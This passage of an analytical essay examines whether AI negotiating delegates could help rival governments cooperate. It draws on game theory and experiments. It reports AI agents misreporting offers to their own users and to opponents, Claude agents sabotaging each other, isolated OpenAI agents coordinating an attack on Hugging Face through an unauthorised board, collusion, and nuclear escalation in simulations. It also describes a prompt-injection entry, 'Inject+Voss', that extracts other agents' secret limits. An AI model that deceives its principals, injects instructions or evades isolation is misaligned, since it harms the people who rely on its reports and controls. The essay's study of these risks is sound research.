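Other experiments suggest that acting through a machine can make people more cooperative. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied simulated cars whose passengers could choose comfort at the environment's expense. Each person gained from being selfish, but everyone did worse if all were selfish. Participants who programmed an autonomous car beforehand cooperated more often than those who decided as they drove. The effect also appeared in a task unrelated to cars.

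De Melo and colleagues attributed the difference to what people noticed when they chose. A driver feels the heat and can switch on the air conditioning immediately. Someone writing a program is further from that reward and thinks more about the wider goal. Programming also means choosing a rule for many occasions, and being selfish every time may look worse than a single selfish act. The person also cannot retaliate on impulse once the program is running.

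*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to the joint-defence game. Group members could contribute to a common fund over several rounds, and they all risked losing what they had kept if the fund missed its target. Groups cooperated more when participants delegated their decisions to artificial agents. The improvement was smaller when delegates and people played in the same group.

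These results support the hopeful view of AI delegates, but rivals may fail to cooperate for a different reason. De Melo's participants were tempted by a selfish reward, and distance weakened the temptation. In the joint-defence game, a side abstains because it fears being the only one to join. Deciding a week earlier reduces that fear only if it changes what each side expects of the other.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues is less encouraging about expectations, because participants tended to assume that artificial agents would contribute less than people. Suppose delegation raises the probability that B joins from 0.6 to 0.75. Joining would then be worth 3 to A and abstaining 2.75, so A should join. But B's greater willingness helps only if A knows about it. If A instead expects B's machine to be selfish and puts the probability at 0.5, A abstains, as it would have done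 without delegates.

The timing also depends on principals not changing their instructions. A leader who can redirect a corrigible AI during a crisis is again in the same position as the driver, able to see the immediate advantage.

### Principals who stay involved

Most governments would want to do more than write instructions and wait. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how the division of control between a person and an AI affects bargaining. In groups of three, 243 participants played a trading game that lasted nine turns. Players held coloured chips with private values and took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two players privately accepted or declined. If one accepted, the trade went ahead with that player, and if both did, one was chosen at random.

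Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "Advisor" proposed a move for the player to approve, a "Coach" commented on the player's own idea, and a "Delegate" made the move itself. Players could also ignore the AI. When asked which game they preferred, 44% chose the one with the Advisor and 19% the one with the Delegate, but only access to the Delegate significantly increased the groups' total earnings.

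In all three games, the AI's proposals created more joint value than the players' own. But with an Advisor or a Coach, players changed, overrode or ignored the AI's suggestions, and went back towards the cautious trades that people make without help. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". The Delegate did better because players didn't filter its proposals.

When others used the Delegate, the surplus of players who did not use it also rose, by 21.6%, because better offers were available. This is encouraging, since the chips' values were private and the AI could have tried to exploit people who had no help. But trades in this game take effect at once, so nobody has to rely on a promise, and nobody can use the chips to attack anyone later. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds in games with other payoffs or longer time horizons.

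The finding about control is the more troubling one for suspicious principals. The players had no history of hostility but still preferred the arrangement that let them reject good proposals. Rival governments would probably reject more good proposals than these players did.

A principal's involvement can also change how the agent behaves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games. In half of them, both agents had only written instructions. In the other half, one agent had a user, played by a language model, to consult instead of a written account of the user's preferences, and the user had to approve the final deal.

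The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Almost all of the gain came from games about a price or the division of a sum. The side with a user earned 35.8% more when the agents haggled over a single good and 25.9% more when they split $100. Having a user made no significant difference in two games where the agents divided several kinds of item and could both gain by trading what they valued less. Users helped their agents claim more but apparently did not help them find better agreements for both sides.

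Agents with a user also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often. Some misstated earlier offers, threatened to turn to buyers who did not exist, or offered things that were not up for negotiation. In 14.3% of games the agent misbehaved towards its own user, for example by reporting a $48 offer as $52. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this conduct and higher payouts.

The agents' misconduct persisted even when the user made no demands and sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", so the agents were not passing on anyone's hostility. The gain in payout disappeared with such a passive user. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model did the judging, and some of the misstatements may have been honest confusion in an agent managing two conversations at once.

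B has little reason to care which explanation is right. If B knows that A's agent becomes less reliable when A's leaders are supervising it, B should give the agent's assurances less weight. Human oversight may make an AI safer for its principal, as intended, but in these games it gave the rival a new reason for distrust.

### What the models themselves bring

Language models are not especially combative by default in ordinary bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models, Bayesian agents (programs that use the rules of probability to update their estimates of other players' values) and 216 people in a bargaining game where all three groups faced the same assigned preferences. The language models favoured conservative trades that others seldom rejected, and ended up with roughly as much as the human players, who took more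 risks.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had models play two-player games over many rounds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once. A human negotiator who treated every breach this way would turn one misunderstanding into a lasting feud.

But GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, even though the payoffs had not changed. This suggests that a principal could pass on its distrust simply through how it describes its rival. The same model might behave differently for a government that describes its rival's last breach as cheating than for one that describes it as a possible accident. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may react differently.

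In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) put three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models played against each other, first announcing their intentions and then choosing what to do, so Payne could check whether their actions matched their announcements. They sometimes signalled one thing and did another, and they reasoned at length about what their opponents believed.

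At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games, although full strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Payne also found that conflict escalated faster when both sides had high credibility. Credibility can help rivals cooperate, since B has less to fear if A credibly promises to join a common defence, but a credible threat from A to strike gives B a reason to strike first. AIs that can make their principals' statements more believable will make threats more believable too.

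These games are not reliable forecasts. The models played leaders, so no principal could restrain them, and no humans played the same games for comparison. A model may also treat a fictional crisis as a story that calls for drama. Still, the sharp contrast with the chip game suggests that models that make cautious offers in a trade task may refuse every concession in a nuclear stand-off. How a principal frames the situation could matter as much as the goal it sets, and a frightened government is likely to frame a negotiation as a confrontation.

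Agents can also come into conflict without any mention of enemies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. According to the trade-press report *When AI Agents Clash*, in one experiment the researchers gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same software project. The report describes the results of such experiments as sabotage and escalation.

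This is a small version of the conflict that the 2022 essay on intent alignment predicted. Agents that discovered the clash could have stopped and asked the people who set the tasks, so the result doesn't show that the conflict was unavoidable. Whether agents ask may depend on their training as much as on the conflict itself.

### Agents that cooperate too readily

In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test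 was scored.

Sharing information in this way can make agents more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents carrying out an attack that might have failed without exploits that others had posted on a message board. It adds that in Anthropic's tests, groups of agents found about as many vulnerabilities as separate agents did for the same amount of text processed, though real attacks probably benefit more from coordination.

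This is not evidence that AIs will overcome the distrust between rivals, because the agents all served one developer. None of them had a principal that feared another agent's principal, or a secret to keep from the others for its own side.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups of models fell into conformity and something like collusion fairly often, although nobody had instructed them to. Safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent it. A government that reads such findings may worry that its own AI negotiator will reach an understanding with the rival's at its expense. It would then have a reason to limit what the two can say to each other, even if that also ruled out some agreements it would have liked.

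### Varying the distrust itself

Almost none of these experiments changes how much the principals distrust each other and then measures what their delegates do. One of the closest attempts studied people bargaining with machines. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which 190 people first said which negotiating tactics, including deceptive ones, they would use. Each then spent ten minutes negotiating with a bot over how to divide a set of items. The bot was either nice or nasty, and either competitive or looking for consensus. Afterwards, the participants answered the same questions about their next negotiation.

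The research this study belongs to concluded that past experience is a key factor in which tactics people find acceptable. This is relevant to distrust because a person who has met a ruthless opponent may prepare for another. But the bots had no principals, and the participants didn't later instruct their own delegates. In a direct test, the experimenter would give some principals a reason to distrust the other side, have them all instruct agents, and observe what the agents did.

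The joint-defence game would suit such a test. Researchers could pair participants, give them the payoffs in the table, and show half of them a record in which their counterpart had usually joined in earlier games. The other half would see a record of repeated betrayal. Each participant would then brief an AI delegate. If the delegates of those shown the betrayals abstained more often, distrust would have passed from the participants to their delegates.

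A second comparison would test whether the AI could correct a mistaken suspicion. The researchers could give some delegates reliable evidence that the counterpart was now willing to join, and withhold it from others. If delegates recommended joining once they had the evidence, that would support the view that AIs can dissolve distrust. If a delegate recommended joining and the participant refused, the obstacle would be the participant's veto. Separate versions could test for commitment problems by letting the payoffs change after an agreement, and for concern about relative gains by paying participants for finishing ahead.

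Experiments would need to hold the delegates' manner constant. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales and keeping them fixed across thousands of negotiations, which would be hard to do with people. They have not yet done this, and they warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80. The method could still help researchers tell whether an agent is cold because its designers made it so or because its principal is afraid.

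Even a well-designed test would involve small stakes. In the car experiment, a participant whose agents won the entire $4,000 every time would have earned a bonus of $4. Nobody in any of these markets risked losing a war or exposing a country's defences. Higher stakes might make principals check their suspicions more carefully, or might make them unwilling to take even a small chance of being wrong. In the joint-defence game, if a betrayed principal lost 10 instead of 2, the trust threshold would rise from 2/3 to 10/11, and a principal that was 90% sure it could trust its rival would still stay out.

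## When rivals care about relative gains

The trust thresholds in the joint-defence game apply to sides that care only about their own payoffs. A side that also minds what its rival gets needs more assurance before it will join, and if it minds enough, no assurance will be sufficient. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued about how much states mind their rivals' gains, and why.

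### Why a state might refuse a profitable deal

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) attacks liberal institutionalism. Liberal institutionalists accept that international politics is anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can enforce their promises, but they think international institutions can help states cooperate anyway. Grieco, a realist, argues that they misunderstand what anarchy does to states.

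*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes the core argument that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, because its security ultimately rests on its own capabilities. On this view, a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gains would be large.

Grieco also expresses this as a formula. If V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's and g is its sensitivity to the gap between them, the state's utility is

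V − g(W − V),

which equals (1 + g)V − gW. Dividing by 1 + g doesn't change which outcomes the state prefers, and gives V − kW, where k = g/(1 + g). The weight k measures how much a principal dislikes each unit its rival gains. A state with g = 1, for example, has a k of 1/2. However large g becomes, k stays below 1.

Lieshout points out that the formula and the verbal argument disagree. If a state expects 25 from an arrangement and its partner expects 60, the state should refuse under the verbal rule. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout regards this as a defect in the formula, but the formula seems more sensible, because if both sides followed the verbal rule, they could sign only agreements with exactly equal gains.

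Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derives states' concern about relative gains from the constraints they face, above all from whether a rival could later use its advantage against them. Earlier work had mostly assumed that states either have this concern or don't. Game Theory 101's course page *The Relative Gains Problem* explains how the mechanism works in trade. A rival can spend its surplus on weapons rather than on schools and hospitals, so a state may prefer no trade to a very unfavourable deal. The rival's extra wealth would be no threat if it could never profit from using force.

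The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell to argue that the two schools mistook an effect for a cause. The schools assumed different preferences, so evidence about what states do could not settle their dispute. Powell treats how much a state cares about relative gains as something to explain.

Nobody in the dispute established how large k is. According to Halás in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, participants in the original debate did not even formalise the coefficient. The values below are therefore illustrative.

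### Three ranges of k

Suppose that A and B each value an outcome at their own payoff minus k times the other's. In the joint-defence game, A's utility is then 4 − 4k if both join and 2 − 2k if both abstain. It is −3k if only A joins, because A gets 0 and B gets 3, and 3 if only B joins. If A thinks B will join with probability p, joining is worth the risk when

p(4 − 4k) + (1 − p)(−3k) ≥ 3p + (1 − p)(2 − 2k).

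This simplifies to 3p(1 − k) ≥ 2 + k, so for any k below 1 the trust threshold is

p ≥ (2 + k) / (3(1 − k)).

When k is 0, the threshold is 2/3, as in the original game. It rises to 0.78 at k = 0.1, 0.92 at k = 0.2, and 1 at k = 1/4. It rises so fast mainly because the reward for joining a willing partner shrinks. That reward was 1 in the original game (4 instead of 3), but it is now 1 − 4k, because joining also raises B's payoff from 0 to 4.

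| Value of k | What kind of game it is | What could get both sides to join |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Assurance game | Enough confidence that the other will join |
| Between 1/4 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Promises that bind both sides |
| Above 1 | Both prefer abstaining together to joining together | Nothing, unless k falls |

At k = 1/2, A's utility is 2 if both join, 1 if both abstain, 3 if only B joins and −1.5 if only A joins. A does better by abstaining whatever B does, although both would rather join together than abstain together. Even an AI certain of B's good faith would have to advise A to abstain, so better information about the rival, the most obvious thing an AI could offer, doesn't help here. A binding mutual promise to join would help, because the two sides would then be choosing between joining together, worth 2 to each, and abstaining together, worth 1.

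Playing the game repeatedly can sometimes replace a binding promise. Suppose A and B expect to keep facing the k = 1/2 game, and each would respond to a betrayal by never joining again. Betrayal gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* objects that if one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there is no second round. A fight against a rogue system might also happen only once.

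When k is above 1, an equal gain for both sides feels like a loss to each. Such rivals would also welcome equal damage to both, because each would be more pleased by the other's loss than hurt by its own. Some wartime enemies may feel this way, but it would be odd for a government in peacetime, and Grieco's formula rules out such preferences.

One side with a high k is enough to prevent cooperation. If A's k is 0 and B's is 1/2, B abstains whatever it expects A to do. A knows this, so it abstains too, even though it doesn't object to B's gains.

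Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but finds that it matters much less if their situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute gains alone. The joint-defence game is not one, and his finding holds there while k is small, because the concern then only raises the threshold. When k exceeds 1/4, however, the concern turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

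### Unequal deals and side payments

Even if a promise binds both sides, they may gain unequally from it. Suppose a deal would give B 5 and A 3, and without it each would get 2. A accepts if

3 − 5k ≥ 2 − 2k,

which means k must be at most 1/3. Above that, A turns down a deal that would leave it half as well off again. The general rule is that a side accepts a deal only if its own gain is at least k times its rival's gain. A's gain here is 1 and B's is 3.

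If B pays A 1, each ends up with 4, and both accept the deal for any k below 1. Other payments can also work. At k = 1/2, both accept any payment from 1/3 to 5/3, but this range shrinks as k rises, until only a payment of 1 is left at k = 1. Concern about relative gains therefore doesn't rule out this deal, but it leaves fewer ways to divide the benefits.

Some gains are hard to compensate for. If B gains more than A because of what it learns from A's records of A's AI systems, B can pay money or open its own records, but A may not think either is worth as much as what it gave away. If B compensates A later, A also has to rely on B's promise.

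Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a third rival, C, stays at 2 whether or not A and B make their unequal deal, and A minds the average payoff of its rivals. The deal raises that average from 2 to 3.5, and A accepts the deal for any k up to 2/3, twice the earlier limit. A falls behind B but moves ahead of C. This result is more encouraging for several competing AI companies than for the United States and China, if each country regards the other as its only serious rival.

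In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco argues that Snidal's assumptions avoid confronting the realist case. He calls Powell's model constructive but says it leaves out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

### Whether powerful AI raises k

Powell's argument suggests a simple way to estimate k. Let q be the probability that B later turns on A, and let d be the units of A's wealth that B could then destroy for each unit it gained from the joint defence. A expects to lose qd for each unit B gains, so it should act as though k = qd, even if it has no objection to B's prosperity as such. If q is 0.2 and d is 0.5, k is 0.1. If A instead puts q at 0.6, k is 0.3, and A abstains even if it is certain that B will join. This estimate of k is probably too high, because it ignores any protection A would get from its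 own gains.

When k comes from fear, it rests partly on a belief that an intent-aligned AI can correct with evidence. If the AI showed its government that q is 0.2 instead of 0.6, it would turn a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. But evidence of B's present intentions may not be enough, because B could change its mind once it has the advantage.

One reason to expect powerful AI to make relative gains matter more is that gains in AI can compound. A side that gets more computing power or better models can use them to develop still better ones. But compounding doesn't affect the decision if both sides' payoffs grow at the same rate. If every payoff doubles twice, A ends up with 12 and B with 20 under the unequal deal, against 8 each without it, and A's limit is still 1/3.

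The deal can fail if the side that is ahead also grows faster. Suppose B's larger share lets it double three times while A doubles only twice. The deal now leads to 12 for A and 40 for B. A gains 4 and B gains 32, so A refuses if k is above 1/8. This can happen even if A's dislike of B's gains hasn't increased, because B's small lead has become much larger.

AI could also increase d, the damage a rival can do with its gains. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that people are likely to exaggerate this effect. Weisiger accepts that the first country to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would gain military advantages, but doubts that these would be decisive.

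His main reason is that war is competitive, so opponents learn to be unpredictable and to spread their risks. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception, but the attack was also a gamble that could have ended with the German army encircled. An AGI might take the best available gamble and still lose. Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing the equipment it lost.

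Weisiger considers cyberattack the most plausible area for a large advantage, but says AGI would have no reliable way into systems physically disconnected from networks. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened after he wrote, makes such an advantage look more plausible, though a company that hosts files on the internet is a much easier target than a disconnected military system.

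Nuclear weapons set a further limit. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon argues that AGI will give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could realistically test an attack on those forces, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Even a state with an enormous economic lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

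If Fearon and Weisiger are right, d is fairly low between nuclear powers, at least for threats to their survival. Their arguments are less reassuring for a state without nuclear weapons. They also concern what AGI could actually do, whereas k depends on what leaders believe. Weisiger expects the pursuit of military AI to be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

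### Power shifts and preventive attack

If a rival's growing power is threatening enough, a state may doubt that refusing to cooperate will suffice and consider attacking. Powell (1996) argues that the danger of war depends on how much the distribution of power differs from the existing division of benefits. If the two match, a state can expect to win little more by force than it already has.

In Fearon's example, the bargaining range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose the two sides split the prize equally, and new AI systems then raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. The bargaining range moves to between 0.6 and 1, so A would rather fight than keep half. B could prevent war by conceding more, but A could now push B's share down to nothing. Fighting before the shift would have been worth 0.3 to B, so B may be tempted to attack early.

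While A is still weak, it can try to buy B off with larger concessions, but perhaps no concession it can make now would compensate B for a long future of getting almost nothing. Powell (2004) derives a general condition under which large, rapid changes in relative power can lead to inefficient outcomes, where an actor's power is the payoff it can secure however the others behave. Compounding gains from AI could plausibly produce such a change.

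In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which this pressure might lead to preventive war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their conclusion is more reassuring than that of the LessWrong essay that applied Fearon's theory to the same race, although neither work can measure the probability directly.

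Burdette and Demelash also find that preventive war is relatively more likely when the aim is to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is to prevent one. The attacker would then be the leader, trying to stop others from catching up, whereas in the standard story it is the side that is falling behind. This complicates joint defence against a rogue system, because the leader would have to share information and access that might help its rival catch up. A leader that would consider war to keep its monopoly is unlikely to give part of it away unless it fears the rogue system more than losing the monopoly.

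The RAND and Perry World House papers disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners, and that a state might feel forced to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Powell's condition supports Brundage on the danger of rapid shifts. But if both sides can see a shift coming, they at least have a chance to negotiate, whereas a state guessing at its rival's progress may attack to prevent a shift that was never going to happen.

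Karl Mueller's paper in the same collection sets out three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can make the attack likely to fail by hiding or hardening its facilities, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive through transparency or shared technology. These methods can work against each other. Hiding a data centre protects it but leaves the rival uncertain, while sharing technology reassures the rival by giving it some of the gains that a worried state would prefer to withhold.

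A willingness to make peace quickly can also encourage attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace*, model war as a series of battles, with chances to negotiate between them. Since both sides want to settle as soon as possible, neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack, so an attacker can expect smaller losses. If AIs made it easier to reach a settlement during a war, they might weaken deterrence in the same way.

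### Abundance and a common enemy

AI could also reduce k. If it makes both sides much richer, they may have less to fight over, and they would have more to lose in a war. Either change would reduce q, the probability that a rival later attacks, and so reduce k.

But k measures how much a side minds its rival's gains relative to how much it values its own. Lieshout assumes that the more of a good a state has, the less it wants another unit, which helps explain why states don't pursue security without limit. If abundance halves the value A places on another unit of its own, but A minds B's gains as much as before, A's k doubles. An increase from 0.15 to 0.3 would turn the joint-defence game into a prisoner's dilemma. Abundance also can't give both sides the same disputed territory or let both of them be ahead.

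A common enemy gives the rivals a more direct reason to cooperate. Lieshout's main objection to Grieco is that Grieco neglects what happens if a state refuses a deal. A state may loathe that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, and still join if the alternative is certain destruction. Suppose that without the unequal deal, the rogue system would leave A and B with 0 each instead of 2. A's gain from the deal is then 3 and B's is 5. A now accepts for any k up to 3/5 instead of 1/3 because it would lose more by refusing, even though its attitude to B hasn't changed.

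A more dangerous rogue system doesn't automatically solve the joint-defence game. If the payoff from both abstaining falls from 2 to 1, the trust threshold at k = 0.1 falls from 0.78 to 0.67. But the limit on k stays at 1/4, because a side that abstains while its rival joins still gets 3. The limit rises only if the rogue system also hurts this lone abstainer. If the lone abstainer's payoff falls from 3 to 2, assurance can work for any k below 1/2.

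Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a comparable result for the United States and China. He begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes accumulating risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, and the countries would then cooperate to stop the technology from spreading. Fearon points to such a risk, as he expects AGI to threaten national security mainly by helping individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

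A common enemy may unite the rivals only briefly. Once they have beaten the rogue system, each still knows what it learned about the other's defences, and neither has the same reason to overlook the other's gains. A principal that anticipates this will decide how much access to grant during the fight using the k it expects to have afterwards.

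## Faster bargaining and what it cannot remove

Rivals who worry about relative gains have fewer agreements that both would accept, and human negotiators may miss many of those that remain. A pact against a rogue system might have twenty clauses covering, for example, which records to share, how often inspectors visit and who can order a shutdown. With three options for each clause, there are about 3.5 billion possible pacts. AI delegates could compare far more of these than a team of diplomats could. But to pick a good one, they also need to know what each side would accept, and each side has reason to misstate that.

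### How an AI-run negotiation might work

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six ways AI could help people reach and keep agreements. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to more powerful AI. In its sketch of automated negotiation, each principal has an AI delegate that takes its side, and the delegates communicate through a neutral AI mediator.

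Each delegate first learns what its principal wants by reading the relevant documents and asking about the points where it is least sure. *The Coasean Singularity*, a study by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of how AI agents could change markets, identifies two ways this can fail. The principal may be unable to state all its preferences, or the agent may misunderstand the ones it does state. Both problems are smaller for a house seller, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than for a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. A government negotiating a security pact is more like the buyer.

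The people within a government may also disagree about what they want. Another of Forethought's sketches describes an AI that interviews 3 to 300 people separately, summarises where they agree and differ, and revises its proposals until they have as much support as possible. Ministers and generals could use it to agree on their priorities before the talks, though it wouldn't settle whose view should prevail if they still disagreed.

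The next step is to search for trades. Suppose A and B have to decide where inspectors may go and how long the pact lasts. A values getting its way on inspection at 3 and on duration at 1, and B's values are the reverse. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 2. If A decides on inspection and B on duration, each gets 3. Diplomats make such trades all the time, but in a pact with twenty clauses the best ones may involve five or six clauses at once.

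The mediator's main job is to handle confidential information. A might be willing to admit inspectors if B shared its records, and B might be willing to make the same trade, but neither wants to offer first. Each delegate can tell the mediator this in private, and the mediator can then propose the exchange to both. Some information still leaks, because B can guess from the proposal that A has not ruled out the exchange.

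Asking a question can reveal something about the asker. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears what the employer would infer. Both sides could commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows, so that no single question would give anything away. A government that asks how quickly its rival could send help may seem to be expecting an attack, but if its delegate always asks, the rival learns nothing from the question.

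Finally, the delegate brings its principal a proposal and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. It should come back earlier if it isn't sure what the principal would want on an important point. The principal can still refuse, and players in the chip-trading experiment often rejected or changed good proposals when they could.

Two hostile states might struggle to find a mediator they both trust. Forethought suggests a trusted third party or, when more is at stake, a cryptographically secure system whose code anyone can read. But it says high-stakes negotiations need security that isn't possible today. If the mediator and both delegates ran on the same company's model, they might all misjudge the same kind of dispute, and one of the rivals would probably suspect the company of favouring the other.

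Forethought warns that these tools could also help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a small group plot a coup, especially if the negotiations are confidential. It still expects faster progress on some versions of the tools to do more good than harm, partly because societies may need better coordination to handle powerful AI safely. Rivals might also use the tools to harm others. For example, A and B might quickly agree to divide a weaker neighbour between them, and both would consider the negotiation a success.

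### What cheaper bargaining changes

Transaction costs are the costs of finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. They draw on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that such costs strongly influence how people organise economic activity.

Easier negotiation would make some neglected agreements worth pursuing. If an agreement would bring each rival a benefit of 8 but negotiating it would take time and effort that each values at 10, both are right to leave it alone. If AI delegates cut that 10 to 1, each comes out 7 ahead. Many useful arrangements between hostile governments could be like this. Shared reporting of small AI accidents, for example, may not justify months of a senior diplomat's time.

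According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), a student-built platform can cut the time farmers and food buyers need to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds. A security pact would take longer because rivals, unlike farmers and food buyers, have to worry that the other side will use what it gains from the deal to attack them.

However, negotiation that takes less effort doesn't always bring agreement sooner. Standard bargaining models assume that people are impatient to finish. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent is limited more by computing power than by time, so it can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and hold out for longer.

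This patience could make it harder for the rivals to learn about each other. When waiting hurts, a side that waits shows that it does not need the deal badly. If AI delegates lose almost nothing by waiting, their principals can hold out whether or not they need the deal badly, and neither side learns much from the other's delay. Delay would be informative again during an attack by a rogue system, but only because it would do real damage.

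### Warmth and trickery in a negotiation contest

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of AI negotiator do well. They invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for AI agents, then had the agents negotiate with each other more than 180,000 times. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, and in the tournament their agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers measured how much value an agent won for itself, how much the two sides created together, how efficiently it negotiated and what impression it made on the other agent.

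Warm (friendly and sympathetic) agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at winning value for themselves, but aggressive agents were more likely to end up without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to win much value.

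A suspicious principal that orders its delegate to be ruthless may therefore be harming itself, and a good adviser would say so. But the evidence that tone matters is mixed, because aggressive instructions made little difference in Anthropic's office market. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers who ran the contest, also thinks warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful, since a side with poor alternatives may put up with cold treatment.

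Warmth in a delegate is also weak evidence that its principal means well, because once governments know that warm delegates do better, even a government that plans to cheat will want one. One of the successful entries, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport and listen like a therapist, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal.

Before negotiating, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, the importance of each issue, what the other side might want and the terms at which it would walk away. Negotiation teachers have long recommended this, but people rarely do it so consistently. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent prompted to prepare this way earned the most points when both sides could gain from trading issues, and left the other agents unusually satisfied. Its prompt also told it to hide its reasoning from them. It could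 create value for both sides while keeping its principal's secrets.

Another entry, "Inject+Voss", stole secrets by sending the other agent a message that looked like a technical instruction. It asked the agent to list its offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Many agents evidently complied, because Inject+Voss was one of the best entries at winning value for itself. The agents it dealt with were among the least satisfied in the contest.

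This trick gives a government a reason not to tell even its own delegate the lowest terms it would accept. A neutral mediator would be an even more attractive target because it holds both sides' secrets. Developers can train agents to resist such messages, but each side would want evidence that the training had worked.

Newer models negotiate well by human standards. *PieArena* (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached just before the task. Models also differed in how often they deceived the other side and in the reputation they earned, which can't be seen from their deals alone. A rival deciding how far to trust a delegate would care about both.

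The negotiations in the MIT contest were all one-off, and nobody had to carry out the agreements. The contest therefore provides evidence about how delegates find and divide gains, but very little about whether rivals would trust the result.

### The trades that private information prevents

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile trades will fail however well the two sides negotiate. Their theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can then secure every worthwhile trade unless one side expects to lose by taking part or an outsider adds money.

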